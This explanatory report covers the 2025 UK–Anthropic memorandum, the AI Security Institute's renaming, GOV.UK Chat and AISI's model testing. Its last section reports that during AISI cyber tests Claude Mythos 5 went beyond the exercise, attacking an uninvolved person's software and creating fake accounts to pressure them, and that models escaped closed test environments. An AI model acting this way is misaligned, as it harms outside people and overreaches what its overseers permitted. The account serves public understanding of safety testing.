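# The UK government's February 2025 memorandum of understanding with Anthropic

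## What was signed, and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out, in fewer than 500 words, what a British ministry and an American artificial intelligence (AI) company hoped to do together. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it on 13 February 2025. The government published it the next day, when it also announced that it was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The memorandum covers online public services, research on the risks of AI, science, infrastructure, start-ups and economic data. It is not legally binding and provides no funding.

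### The bodies and plans involved

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chat assistant and other organisations build into their software. It is one of a few companies working on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Partnerships*, a page on Anthropic's website, describes the company as "an AI safety and research company".

The ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which no longer exists. The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak created it in 2023 to give science and technology their own Cabinet seat, and Andy Burnham broke it up in his first week as prime minister in July 2026, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists where DSIT's responsibilities went. The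 Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website and app, went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department. The subjects Kyle alone signed for are now split among three departments, and the fact sheet does not specify who inherits agreements such as the one with Anthropic.

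The AI Security Institute (AISI under both its old and new names) is the government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. The government set it up in 2023. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers, had tested 30 frontier models and had £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026).

That progress report refers back to the plan from which the memorandum takes much of its language. Soon after Labour won the 2024 election, Kyle commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to plan how AI could help the economy grow and be used more widely in public services. The result, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted public bodies to survey what AI could do for them, test it on a small scale and then roll out what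 worked, an approach he called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". For the survey stage, he recommended two-way partnerships in which officials would learn early about AI suppliers' coming products and tell the companies what the state needed. He also wanted AISI to keep growing.

His last recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with the power to make deals with private companies and the job of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". Ministers agreed on the day of publication. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) promised a "new function" to support national champions, with further details by spring 2025. This became the Sovereign AI Unit, a government fund set up within DSIT in 2025 and chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). It has up to £500 million in backing. In February 2025 the unit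 was at most a few weeks old, and details of what it would do were not yet due.

Memoranda of understanding are common in Whitehall. The UK government's *Cross-departmental Memorandums of Understanding* defines one as a non-legally binding agreement between two parties that "shows intended common actions". The University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, which advises the university's own staff, similarly says that under English law a memorandum signals willingness to work together and creates no obligations except where it expressly does so. A non-binding memorandum can still have commercial content. Those covered by the government guidance are deals with cloud computing companies, and they contain negotiated prices, security principles and exit terms that public bodies then copy into their contracts. The Anthropic memorandum has no content of that kind and is closer to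 a diplomatic communiqué. Anthropic has since agreed a comparable memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry, in October 2026, covering technical exchanges on model safety, capability building and responsible adoption, as Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*.

### From Paris to Munich

Earlier in the week of the signing, governments and companies had met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to a summit on AI safety that Britain hosted in 2023. The United States and the UK declined to sign the closing declaration, and the British government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) linked these events to the renaming of AISI and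 concluded that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration.

The timing suggests it. The phrase "AI opportunities" in the memorandum's title is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was already on the cover of Clifford's plan on 13 January, a week before Donald Trump returned to office.

Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum on Thursday 13 February. The first press reports appeared at 00:01 London time on Friday, so the government had apparently briefed reporters in advance. Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference later that day, which Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* counts as three days after the Paris summit. The government published his speech as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. It opens with the growth and jobs he expected from AI, is mostly about AI's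 security risks, and does not mention Anthropic. The government press office announced the agreement with Anthropic and the institute's renaming together in one release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

### The new name

The release tied AISI's new name to AI risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team at the institute would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team would look early on at how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had said they would outlaw possession of AI tools optimised for making such images. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

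The release also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. These assurances are hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier programme. Meyer pointed out that AISI had looked at whether AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport and emergency services use it, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. Ten days later, Kyle used more careful wording in a written statement to MPs, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. A minister repeated the statement in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle's later wording fits the record better, because societal questions had been a smaller part of the institute's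 remit. The government was now removing that part, over the objections of outside researchers such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

On the same day, 24 February, Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) told her that the work on bias would continue in DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and in its work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption across the economy. He added that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, whether open or closed.

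The letter also includes a risk that the press release omitted. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that danger would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He had put it more strongly at the Munich conference, where he said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". He said AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control.

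This counts against Meyer's claim that AISI no longer seemed to be concerned with AI "running amok". His article went out before the speech, and the examples in the press release are all of people misusing AI, so his impression was reasonable at the time, but it was wrong. By October 2026 the government was giving the subject higher priority. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to explore stronger legal protection for hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight.

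The memorandum is dated 13 February, the day before Kyle announced the name change, but it already refers to Anthropic's partnership with the "AI Security Institute". Unless someone edited the text overnight, DSIT had settled on the new name before the signing and Anthropic knew of it.

### The text, clause by clause

Section I is a preamble and imposes no obligations. The two sides agree that AI could "revolutionize how governments operate" and affect almost every part of society, and they declare a shared intention to work on its most consequential opportunities. They want AI to develop in line with "shared economic prosperity, improved public services and increased personal opportunity", a list that comes almost word for word from Kyle's foreword to the Action Plan. The section uses both the American spelling "revolutionize" and the British "recognise", which may mean that it had drafters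 from both countries.

Section II has the most substance, and it begins with public services. The government and Anthropic "are collaborating to explore" how advanced AI tools might improve the way people in the UK get government information and services online. They do not undertake to build a service, and the section names none. The stated aim is to advance good practice in the public sector's use of frontier AI and to foster close cooperation between government and "leading AI innovators", in the plural.

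The next clause sets out three guiding principles: responding to public needs, preserving privacy, and building trust. Its subject is "the government", so only the government takes these on. Anthropic makes no matching commitment about, for example, what it would do with the questions that members of the public typed into such a service. This may just be a division of labour, since a department would be responsible for any service it ran, but it leaves the company's duties entirely to later contracts.

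Section II ends with a commitment on security. DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through the company's partnership with AISI, to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they carry, and will work together to reduce those risks. This is the firmest promise in the document, because "will" is firmer than "explore", but it continues work that was already under way. Joint research between AISI and Anthropic after February 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the memorandum achieved anything.

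Section III is even looser. The parties "intend to deepen" their partnership "by exploring additional opportunities", so they state only an intention to explore. The section then lists four areas.

- **Science.** The parties would look at how AI can speed up research, combining Anthropic's capabilities with British strengths in research and in data. The clause has no named field, dataset or institution.
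- **Supply chain.** The whole entry is "Securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure." It could refer to chips, data centres, energy or protection against sabotage. Clifford's plan dealt at length with data centres and computing power, which makes those the likeliest meaning, but the clause has no verb to show who would do what.
- **The innovation economy.** Start-ups, universities and other organisations would draw on Anthropic's "state-of-the-art systems and tools". Of the four areas this one comes nearest to describing customers for the company's products, and it has no price, discount or quantity.
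- **Situational awareness.** The government would use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's research on how people use Claude across jobs and tasks, to see how AI was entering the economy. Anthropic had launched the index that same week.

The memorandum ends with two sentences on its legal force. The first describes it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase means that the memorandum does not affect any existing or future contract between the parties. The second sentence, which is clumsily worded, states that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This is best read as meaning that it neither commits the government to buy from Anthropic nor prevents it from doing so, and that it gives the company no advantage over rivals in a tender. To pay for Claude, DSIT would need a separate contract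 made under the ordinary public procurement rules. The later GOV.UK projects are separate from the memorandum for the same reason.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. This did not breach the memorandum, which is voluntary and does not require the company to hand over models. On 3 December 2026, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore still counted Anthropic among the developers with which AISI has strong relationships, in a written answer that appears as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

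The memorandum omits much of what one might expect in an agreement between a state and a supplier. It has no budget, timetable, list of deliverables, review date or expiry date, and it assigns no committee or named official to carry the work forward. It has no terms for sharing data, although privacy is one of its principles and data on the use of Claude is one of its subjects. It is not exclusive, so the government remained free to sign the same agreement with Anthropic's competitors. Much of this is normal for this type of document, but it makes the results hard to judge. Without deliverables, nobody can show that either side fell short, and either side can present almost any later joint project as a result of the agreement.

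### What the two sides and the press made of it

The memorandum does not mention Claude. It refers only to "advanced AI tools" and, in the clause on the innovation economy, to Anthropic's "systems and tools". In its announcement on the day of the signing, however, Anthropic wrote that the collaboration would focus on Claude's potential to improve how people in the UK find and use government information and services. Anthropic also wrote that it would "establish" best practices, a stronger word than the memorandum's "advance". The announcement left out the memorandum's three guiding principles and its sentence about legal force.

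The rest of Anthropic's announcement follows Section III closely, then describes existing customers. The District of Columbia's health department had used Claude to create a bilingual chatbot, and the European Parliament was using it to search its archives. Swindon Borough Council, in south-west England, was using a Claude-based tool before the memorandum existed to turn complex documents into formats that people with learning disabilities can read more easily. The list is marketing, and a reader who saw only that page would take the memorandum for a plan to put Claude into British public services.

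The government's press release calls the partnership "the work of the UK's new Sovereign AI unit", but the memorandum doesn't mention the unit. The only public bodies in it are DSIT and AISI. Officials from the unit could have negotiated the memorandum without putting their team's name in it, but the only evidence of the unit's role is the government's own statement, made before it had explained what the unit was. The choice of partner did fit Clifford's plan for the unit, which was to build up British champions but also allowed for deals with companies "already at the frontier".

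The release also uses the terms "agreement" and "partnership" instead of "memorandum", and does not mention that the document is non-binding. It omits the supply chain and the Economic Index. It adds that the UK would seek further agreements with other leading AI companies, which the memorandum does not mention. Claude appears only in a quotation from Amodei, who looked forward to "exploring" how the assistant could help government agencies.

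Reporters working from this material at midnight described the agreement differently. Computer Weekly called it a "tie-up". Meyer, writing for *Fortune*, called it a "major deal", though he noted that nobody had mentioned financial terms and that the arrangement was not exclusive. He also credited the government with the phrase about helping Britain "adapt its workforce and innovation strategies", which appears in Anthropic's announcement but not in the memorandum or the government's release.

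Hersey (2025) made the strongest claims in *US AI developer partners with UK government on sovereign AI*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. He wrote that the government was appointing Anthropic to develop its plans for sovereign AI, and that Anthropic was supplying its assistant to government agencies. The memorandum provides for neither, and its last sentence leaves purchasing to later decisions. The mistake may have come from the press release, which credited the Sovereign AI Unit with the deal and then quoted Amodei on Claude and government agencies. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic had won a contract.

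## Claude in government services: the GOV.UK assistant and GOV.UK Chat

Anthropic later worked for the British government, but only after a tender that DSIT valued at £0. GDS has since used Claude in two systems. One is a pilot assistant for jobseekers, which Anthropic agreed to help build. The other is GOV.UK Chat, a question-answering assistant that GDS built itself, first on OpenAI's models and later on Claude. GDS opened it to all users of the GOV.UK app in March 2026. The two systems are easy to confuse, partly because DSIT at first planned a single product.

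### The tender for a jobseekers' assistant

DSIT began looking for partners on 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after the signing. Its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) was a "preliminary market engagement" notice, which alerts companies to a possible contract without obliging the department to award one. The notice concerned agentic AI, which takes steps towards a user's goal instead of only answering questions, and its full title referred to an "agentic AI powered GOV.UK Chat".

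Officials organised the work around the Action Plan's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach and would decide at each stage whether to continue. For the Scan phase, they had worked in "two-way partnerships with AI vendors" and carried out user research. The Pilot, in 2025/26, would test AI agents on education, apprenticeships and careers for people aged 16 to 34. If the idea proved valuable and workable, the Scale phase in 2026/27 would give every group of users an agentic GOV.UK Chat.

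The department wanted companies that were developing agents on their own large language models, the kind of model behind Claude and ChatGPT. It told consultancies, integrators and licensing firms that the exercise was not relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. Few companies train such models, so the field was small, although the notice listed the opportunity as suitable for small businesses and charities. Interested firms had six days to sign up for a half-hour webinar.

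DSIT had tentatively planned for a contract to start in mid-May, but it did not issue the tender until August. In *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, released two days before the tender, the UK government asked frontier AI labs to lend specialists for six to twelve months. They would build a prototype with government experts, and the government would own the product. Ministers now spoke of a national rollout from late 2027, well after the date in the March notice.

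DSIT published the tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), as an open competition on 18 August, with bids due by noon on 12 September. The contract would last a year from 1 October 2025, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027, and DSIT put its value at £0. The focus had moved from young people's choices to "(re)entering the workforce". The published notice did not repeat the March warning to consultancies, but it referred bidders to a procurement portal for the conditions for taking part.

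The trade association techUK told its members in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) that the main contract was a 12-month pro bono pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment". It acknowledged that working unpaid would limit who took part, and said that paid contracts for integration, security, testing and other specialist work would probably follow, subject to approvals. The "pathway" wording is techUK's, while DSIT's notices make any larger contract conditional on the pilot succeeding.

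### Anthropic's appointment

On 27 January 2026, nearly four months after the planned start date, Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it. The assistant would run on Claude and begin with employment. It would give personal career advice, help people get training, explain what support they could claim and direct them to services that suited their circumstances. It would also remember earlier conversations so that returning users would not have to start again. Users would control what it remembered and could opt out at any time.

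Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside civil servants and developers at GDS so that the government could eventually maintain the system on its own. This commitment is more concrete than anything in the memorandum, but it is hard to check because neither side has said what independent maintenance would involve. Even if officials could run the software around Claude themselves, they would still depend on Anthropic for the model unless the assistant could also use other companies' models.

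Anthropic called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. The claim has some basis. The March notice included partnerships with AI vendors in the Scan phase, and the memorandum, signed a few weeks earlier, was likely one of them. By August, Anthropic had had six months to learn what the department wanted.

But DSIT put the work out to open tender, and the memorandum gave Anthropic no claim on later purchases. The UK government's announcement, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, called the arrangement a "new partnership" and mentioned neither the memorandum nor the tender. A company with its own frontier model and the means to work unpaid for a year would have been a strong bidder even without the memorandum. DSIT has not said how many others bid or how it scored them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the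 earlier relationship made a difference. The memorandum may well have prepared Anthropic to bid, but calling the assistant the memorandum's "outcome" overstates the connection.

### A pilot that ended almost as soon as it was announced

According to the January release, a pilot was expected to begin "later this year". Seven weeks later, on 16 March, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told an MP that GDS was running the pilot and that it would be "concluding soon". The MP had asked how the assistant was affecting user satisfaction, call centre volumes and the accuracy of information. Murray gave no results, but said that GDS would evaluate the concept after the pilot and consider accuracy and value in its final report. His answer appears in *Government Departments* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

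Murray was also the minister quoted in the January release, so the two statements should agree. Work may have begun under the contract before the announcement. More probably, "pilot" had come to mean something smaller than a public trial. The UK government's *GOV.UK app*, a page of its digital roadmap, says GDS's "first pilot" of an AI assistant helped it understand how such a tool could help people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and take a next step, such as applying for a job or an apprenticeship.

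A GDS team called AI Studio has described a prototype that closely matches this. In *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys*, Rodger explains that an agent first talks with the user to establish their aims and constraints. The system then combines the conversation with data from the National Careers Service, the King's Trust and O*NET, an American database of occupations, to generate career suggestions and a step-by-step plan. The team tested it with 16 to 24-year-olds and found the first signals "very positive". Rodger quotes one happy participant but gives no numbers. Neither she nor the roadmap names Anthropic, so the link to its contract is likely but unconfirmed. She also doesn't mention memory between visits, one of the main functions Anthropic had announced.

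GDS does not appear to have published the evaluation Murray promised. The procurement record, also headed *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), listed the two notices from 2025 and no award when it was last archived in March 2026. A contract valued at zero may not require an award notice, but without one the terms are unknown. The contract's first year, by the tender's dates, ended on 1 October 2026, and neither side seems to have announced an extension.

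In July 2026, GDS's anniversary post *GOV.UK app* (2026) described the service as still "exploring" how agentic AI could help users complete tasks. The roadmap's next agentic step, planned for March 2027, is an upgrade to GOV.UK Chat. The upgrade is close to what DSIT had in mind in March 2025, except that the roadmap promises better and more conversational answers and leaves acting on a user's behalf for later.

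The assistant may also have lost out to other priorities. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a review of a set of government AI projects, concluded that departments could pilot AI well but were slow to scale it because of procurement constraints, unready data and difficulty proving value early. GDS decided to concentrate on fewer, larger projects. Its examples were AI tutoring and medical diagnosis, and did not include help for jobseekers.

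### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

GOV.UK Chat predates the memorandum. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) dates the first prototype to July 2023. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The facts are supposed to come from GOV.UK, while the model supplies the wording and some of the judgement.

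Much of the processing happens before a user asks a question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. GDS excludes document types that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages, and splits these at their headings into about 700,000 passages. An Amazon model called Titan turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. These figures come from GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official public record of the system.

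When a question arrives, software checks it for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards, and rejects the question if it finds one. The language model then classifies the message. Greetings, requests for advice and harmful requests each get a different response, and an ambiguous question gets a request for clarification. A question that GOV.UK guidance can answer goes on to the search.

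Titan converts the question into numbers too, and the system retrieves the passages that are closest in meaning. Someone asking about overpaid tax can reach a page on refunds even if the page uses different words. The system then reorders the results to put current and relevant guidance first, using weights that GDS's data scientists and content specialists worked out for different types of document.

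Claude receives the best passages and instructions to answer only from them and cite the pages. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, Claude gives a partial answer. In a further automated check, a language model reviews the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice, and blocks it if it fails. Users see links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. These precautions are necessary because the restriction to GOV.UK content depends partly on Claude following GDS's instruction to ignore what it learned in training, which GDS cannot remove from the model.

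GDS has addressed privacy, one of the memorandum's principles, through the system's design. Claude runs in cloud accounts that GDS controls, and according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice*, Anthropic doesn't store or have access to the questions. GDS keeps conversations for 12 months, even if a user clears the history on their phone.

### The move from OpenAI to Claude

The original design, *Pilot technical architecture*, specified OpenAI for writing the answers. GDS had switched to Claude by 14 July 2025, when an engineering note, *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), recorded that Claude was already writing answers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several suppliers. The engineers were moving from Amazon's general-purpose connection, which works with many companies' models, to Anthropic's own software because the general one did not support all of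 Claude's features. The change added functions such as citations but tied the code somewhat more closely to one supplier.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra confirmed the change for the government in a written House of Lords answer in October 2025. She said earlier versions of Chat had tested OpenAI's models and the current phase was evaluating Claude (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). In a second answer on 10 November, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she said GDS reached Anthropic's models through an existing agreement with Amazon Web Services and that civil servants were developing Chat "entirely within" GDS.

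In the official record of the system, however, GDS lists Anthropic as a third party that gave general advice and engineering support, and enters the procurement type as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", a phrase it does not explain. The two accounts are compatible if Amazon supplied the model and Anthropic's staff advised the civil servants who wrote the code. That advice is the part of Chat that the memorandum is most likely to have influenced, since any Bedrock customer could access Claude without a memorandum.

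### What the pilots measured

GDS ran two public pilots and reported on both in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The web pilot began in 2024, when Chat was apparently still using OpenAI's models. The app pilot used Claude and ran on iPhones for four weeks in autumn 2025.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |
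| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false. GDS also states that Chat outperforms widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but its report includes no scores for them.

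Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If GDS measured accuracy only on the questions Chat answered, about four in five in-scope questions get an accurate reply. That is useful for navigating GOV.UK, but someone deciding whether to claim a benefit would be wise to follow the links. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which GDS attributed to prioritising accuracy and to using the latest frontier models, which were more powerful but slower than earlier ones.

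The approval ratings are much weaker evidence. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied, but there were only 45 responses. Sampling error alone gives the first figure a range of about 60% to 86%, and people who answer surveys may not be typical users. Nearly 70% of users had already found the 2023 prototype useful, so these surveys cannot show that people value Chat more than they did before the move to Claude.

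The safety result was better. Users tried 508 times across the two pilots to trick Chat into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, and every attempt failed. AISI had helped test the defences beforehand and had warned that no such system could be guaranteed to stop every attempt.

It is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy is due to Claude, because GDS credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models without dividing the improvement between them. Between the early versions and the app pilot, its staff changed how they filtered and split pages, ranked search results, handled unclear questions and instructed the model. Any of these changes could have raised the score without a change of model. To isolate Claude's contribution, GDS would have to run the same questions through the same system with an OpenAI model in Claude's place, and publish both scores. GDS did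 compare models internally, including open source ones. Sam Dub, Chat's lead product manager, wrote in reply to a reader that the team chose the one that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed, which is a good reason to think Claude helped.

The case for crediting the memorandum with Chat's use of Claude is even weaker. GDS had been improving Chat since 2023, could get Claude through Amazon, and said it chose Claude for its performance. In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic claimed the jobseekers' assistant as an outcome of the memorandum but did not say the same of Chat.

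### Release to the public

GDS opened Chat to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users by mid-May, so fewer than 2% of them had tried Chat. By July GDS was describing the number of Chat users only as "thousands".

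The UK government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "instant" answers and less pressure on helplines. It noted that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and cited unnamed research suggesting that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. During the quiet launch, Chat was handling about 300 questions a day. More people will have used it since, but GDS does not seem to have published any evidence that calls have fallen. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, and Chat cannot replace that adviser.

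Access is narrower than the release implied. The release addressed "people across the UK", but the roadmap describes the app as available in England and Wales. Users need a fairly recent smartphone and a government login, and must opt in. Computer Weekly reported that the app requires Android 10 or later, and that the government's accessibility statement acknowledges that people using an external keyboard cannot easily navigate parts of it. GDS had intended from the start to put Chat on the GOV.UK website as well, as *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) explained. In March 2026, GDS expected to start testing ways to do this later in the year, but it does not appear to have announced a public web version since.

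GDS still labels Chat "experimental". Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, used the word when describing the three screens that tell new users what Chat is for, warn that it can make mistakes and ask for consent to the use of their conversations. The last model GDS named publicly was Claude Sonnet 4, in October 2025. The UK government's guidance for users, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), states only that Chat uses the same model as Anthropic's own chatbot. GDS built the system so that it could upgrade to new models, and Dub wrote that the choice of model remained under regular review, so GDS could replace Claude.

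## Security testing, economic data and the other areas of joint work

DSIT and Anthropic continued their research collaboration through AISI, as the memorandum had promised. AISI tested at least two of Anthropic's most capable models in 2026, and in October AISI and Anthropic published parallel studies of a serious incident in one of those tests. In September, however, Anthropic launched a newer model without letting AISI test it first. The memorandum's other aims, on economic data, science, infrastructure and start-ups, are harder to connect with later events.

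### How AISI tests a model

AISI cannot require developers to give it access to their models. Leading developers voluntarily let it test theirs before release, as Stan (2026) explains in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The developer first gives AISI access to the model, sometimes in a version without the protections ordinary customers get. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 for hacking skills, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testing without safeguards better shows what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

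AISI's researchers then set the model tasks, such as a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. They study the records of what the model did and repeat the exercise many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. AISI also examines the chemical, biological and loss-of-control risks that Kyle emphasised in 2025, and has published work in the journal *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people.

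Testing before release gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. AISI helps to develop and test safeguards, but it cannot order a company to adopt them or delay a launch. Pre-release testing, AISI's work on safeguards and these limits on its powers all predate the memorandum.

### What AISI found in Claude Mythos

Mythos is a line of Claude models with strong hacking skills, which Anthropic supplies only to approved partners. AISI published an evaluation of a preview version in April 2026. The preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

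In July, AISI discovered that models had taken actions against real people during its cyber tests. AISI had connected the test system to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic later confirmed that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected outsiders. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone with no part in the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also misbehaved.

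AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately, and both published their findings on 23 October. AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), addressed an obvious defence of the model. Mythos 5 was taking part in a simulated exercise, so it might have believed that its targets were simulated too. If so, it had made a factual mistake and had not knowingly set out to harm anyone.

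The researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and observed the model's behaviour and reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This considerably weakens the defence that it thought its targets were part of the test, although a model that answers a direct question correctly may not apply that answer in the middle of a long task.

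Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They advised testers to treat this behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The rate of nine runs in 43 is a poor guide to how often Claude would do this for ordinary customers, because AISI tested a restricted model on a hacking task without the usual cyber safeguards.

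The incident also exposed a weakness in AISI's laboratory. The institute has since improved its monitoring and the barriers around its test systems, and Anthropic noted that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. The Next Web reported that in early September Anthropic published a review of four similar incidents, in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed.

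This is the kind of research the memorandum's security clause describes, but AISI tests rival companies' models too.

### The model AISI did not receive

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not submitted it to AISI beforehand, and Ruberry based his Semafor article on that report. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that US developers were becoming protectionist.

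Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. In its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations". It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Stan noted that Anthropic appeared to have complied,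 but the company declined to comment.

The official's account does not explain how AISI could test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. American officials had either already finished with Astra or applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed.

Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. His evidence is of a White House request, so the claim goes further than the evidence supports. Stan identifies only Mythos 5.1 as actually withheld.

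The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office, which had taken over AISI in July, said the institute continued to work closely with the industry, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of Astra. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. According to The Next Web, the EU's cyber security agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either, though it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

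The US government relented in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in *The Straits Times* based on a story in *The Telegraph*, said that American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the Trump administration. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. On 12 October he said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

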